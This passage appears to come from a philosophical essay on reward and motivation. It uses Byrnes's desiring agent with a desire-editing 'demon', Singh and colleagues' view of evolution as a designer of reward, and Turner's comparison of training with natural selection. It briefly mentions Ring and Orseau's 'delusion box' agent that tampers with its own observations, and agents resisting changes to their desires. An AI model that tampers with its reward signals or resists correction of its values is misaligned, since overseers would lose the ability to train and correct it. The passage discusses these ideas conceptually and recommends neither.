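He divides the planner into two parts. One is an agent with desires, whom he calls Dedra, who has a detailed model of the world and plans to bring about whatever she finds desirable. The other is a little demon that knows nothing about the world but can see the reward signal and edit her desires. If Dedra expects a party to be worth 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon notices the gap and lowers the desirability of whatever she happens to be thinking about, perhaps the music or the host.

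The demon represents the learning rule, and Dedra's desires represent the value function. Byrnes calls the pair a reward-maximising agent, although Dedra by herself just acts on her desires. But "maximising" overstates what even the pair does. The demon corrects desires only after the event and by crude rules, so the pair could miss a large reward from an action Dedra had never thought of trying.

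Byrnes thinks Dedra could, to some extent, come to desire the reward signal itself, because she may be thinking about the signal when a reward arrives. But other desires form first. A child learns early on that sweets are delightful, and once she expects exactly the reward she gets from them, the demon has nothing to correct. So if she learns years later that sweets work by triggering signals in her brain, the demon doesn't attach any desire to that fact.

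Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong drive, wanting only reward. He suggests that nearly everybody has something like the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one, which fits how most people respond to the experience machine. He doubts, though, that the feeling of pleasure is quite the same as the reward signal. His argument also relies on a simplified model, and the case of the woman with the electrode shows that a person can come much closer to the strong drive when a device keeps delivering the signal.

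Dedra may also have opinions about the demon. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his preference for chocolate ice cream changed to strawberry, but would mind very much if his brain made him gradually stop loving his children. Someone whose real aim was reward should be equally content with both changes, as long as the new desires brought as much reward, but few parents would be. If the conscious self is like Dedra, it was shaped by reward but would resist some of the changes that reward could make to it.

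Because the demon doesn't understand the world, it also leaves Dedra with conflicting desires, like Ruth's craving for a cigarette and her wish to quit.

### Evolution as a designer

Nobody designed Ruth, but Singh and colleagues suggest treating evolution as her designer. The base utility is then reproductive success, and her brain's reward signals are the reward function. They argue that rewards for eating, sex, play and exploration persisted because they helped learners reproduce in many environments. On this view, sex differs from childhood play only in how directly it is connected to having descendants.

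A limited agent needs such rewards. If a girl got a reward only when she had a child, she would learn nothing from it for twenty years or so, and then she couldn't tell which of her millions of earlier actions had helped. Rewards for food, company and exploration arrive in time for her to learn from them. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent who fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by caring about descendants alone. An agent without that understanding does better if it also cares about intermediate steps like eating, which plays the same role as the bait in the fishing example.

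People also tamper with their reward signal, for instance by using saccharin and nicotine. A smoker resembles Ring and Orseau's agent with a delusion box, a device that lets it alter its own observations. But smoking also makes her cough and costs her money, and unlike the agent, she may wish she had never started.

People's aims often match neither the reward signal nor reproductive success. For example, a woman may leave her money to a donkey sanctuary, though the donkeys' care will bring her neither reward nor descendants. Turner compares training, which selects programs that earn reward, with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left descendants, to argue that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it. The comparison does show this. But selection acts on genes over many generations, while reward acts on one brain many times a day, so reward might still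 shape a person's aims much more closely than reproductive success does.

### Does evolution have a utility?

Comparing evolution to a designer assumes that evolution maximises something. This holds in the simulations because Singh and colleagues defined success as eating and measured it. Nobody does this in nature, and natural selection doesn't always increase any obvious quantity.

Imagine a forest in which trees compete for light. A tall tree shades its neighbours but has to spend energy on its trunk that could have gone into seeds. Suppose the numbers of seeds are as follows:

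| Forest | Seeds from each short tree | Seeds from each tall tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all trees are short | 100 | 120 |
| Nearly all trees are tall | 60 | 80 |

A tall tree produces more seeds than a short one, whether the trees around it are all short or all tall. If the same holds for mixed forests and height is inherited, tall trees take over. Each tree then produces 80 seeds, down from 100 when all the trees were short, so a forester who wanted more seeds would have cut down the first tall tree.

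Even if we say that evolution maximises success relative to competitors, no single ranking of forests as better or worse follows. The shares of tall and short trees always add up to 100%, so one kind can gain only if the other loses. Biologists can use fitness to explain which traits spread without supposing that anyone prefers the result.

Strictly speaking, evolution gave Ruth no base utility, because there was no designer to judge the results. Evolution can explain why she has her reward signals and why cigarettes exploit them so easily, but it can't make her aims mistaken. Ruth isn't cheating anyone if she prefers evenings with her friends to having more descendants, but she would be cheating the doctor if she had a friend take the breath test for her.
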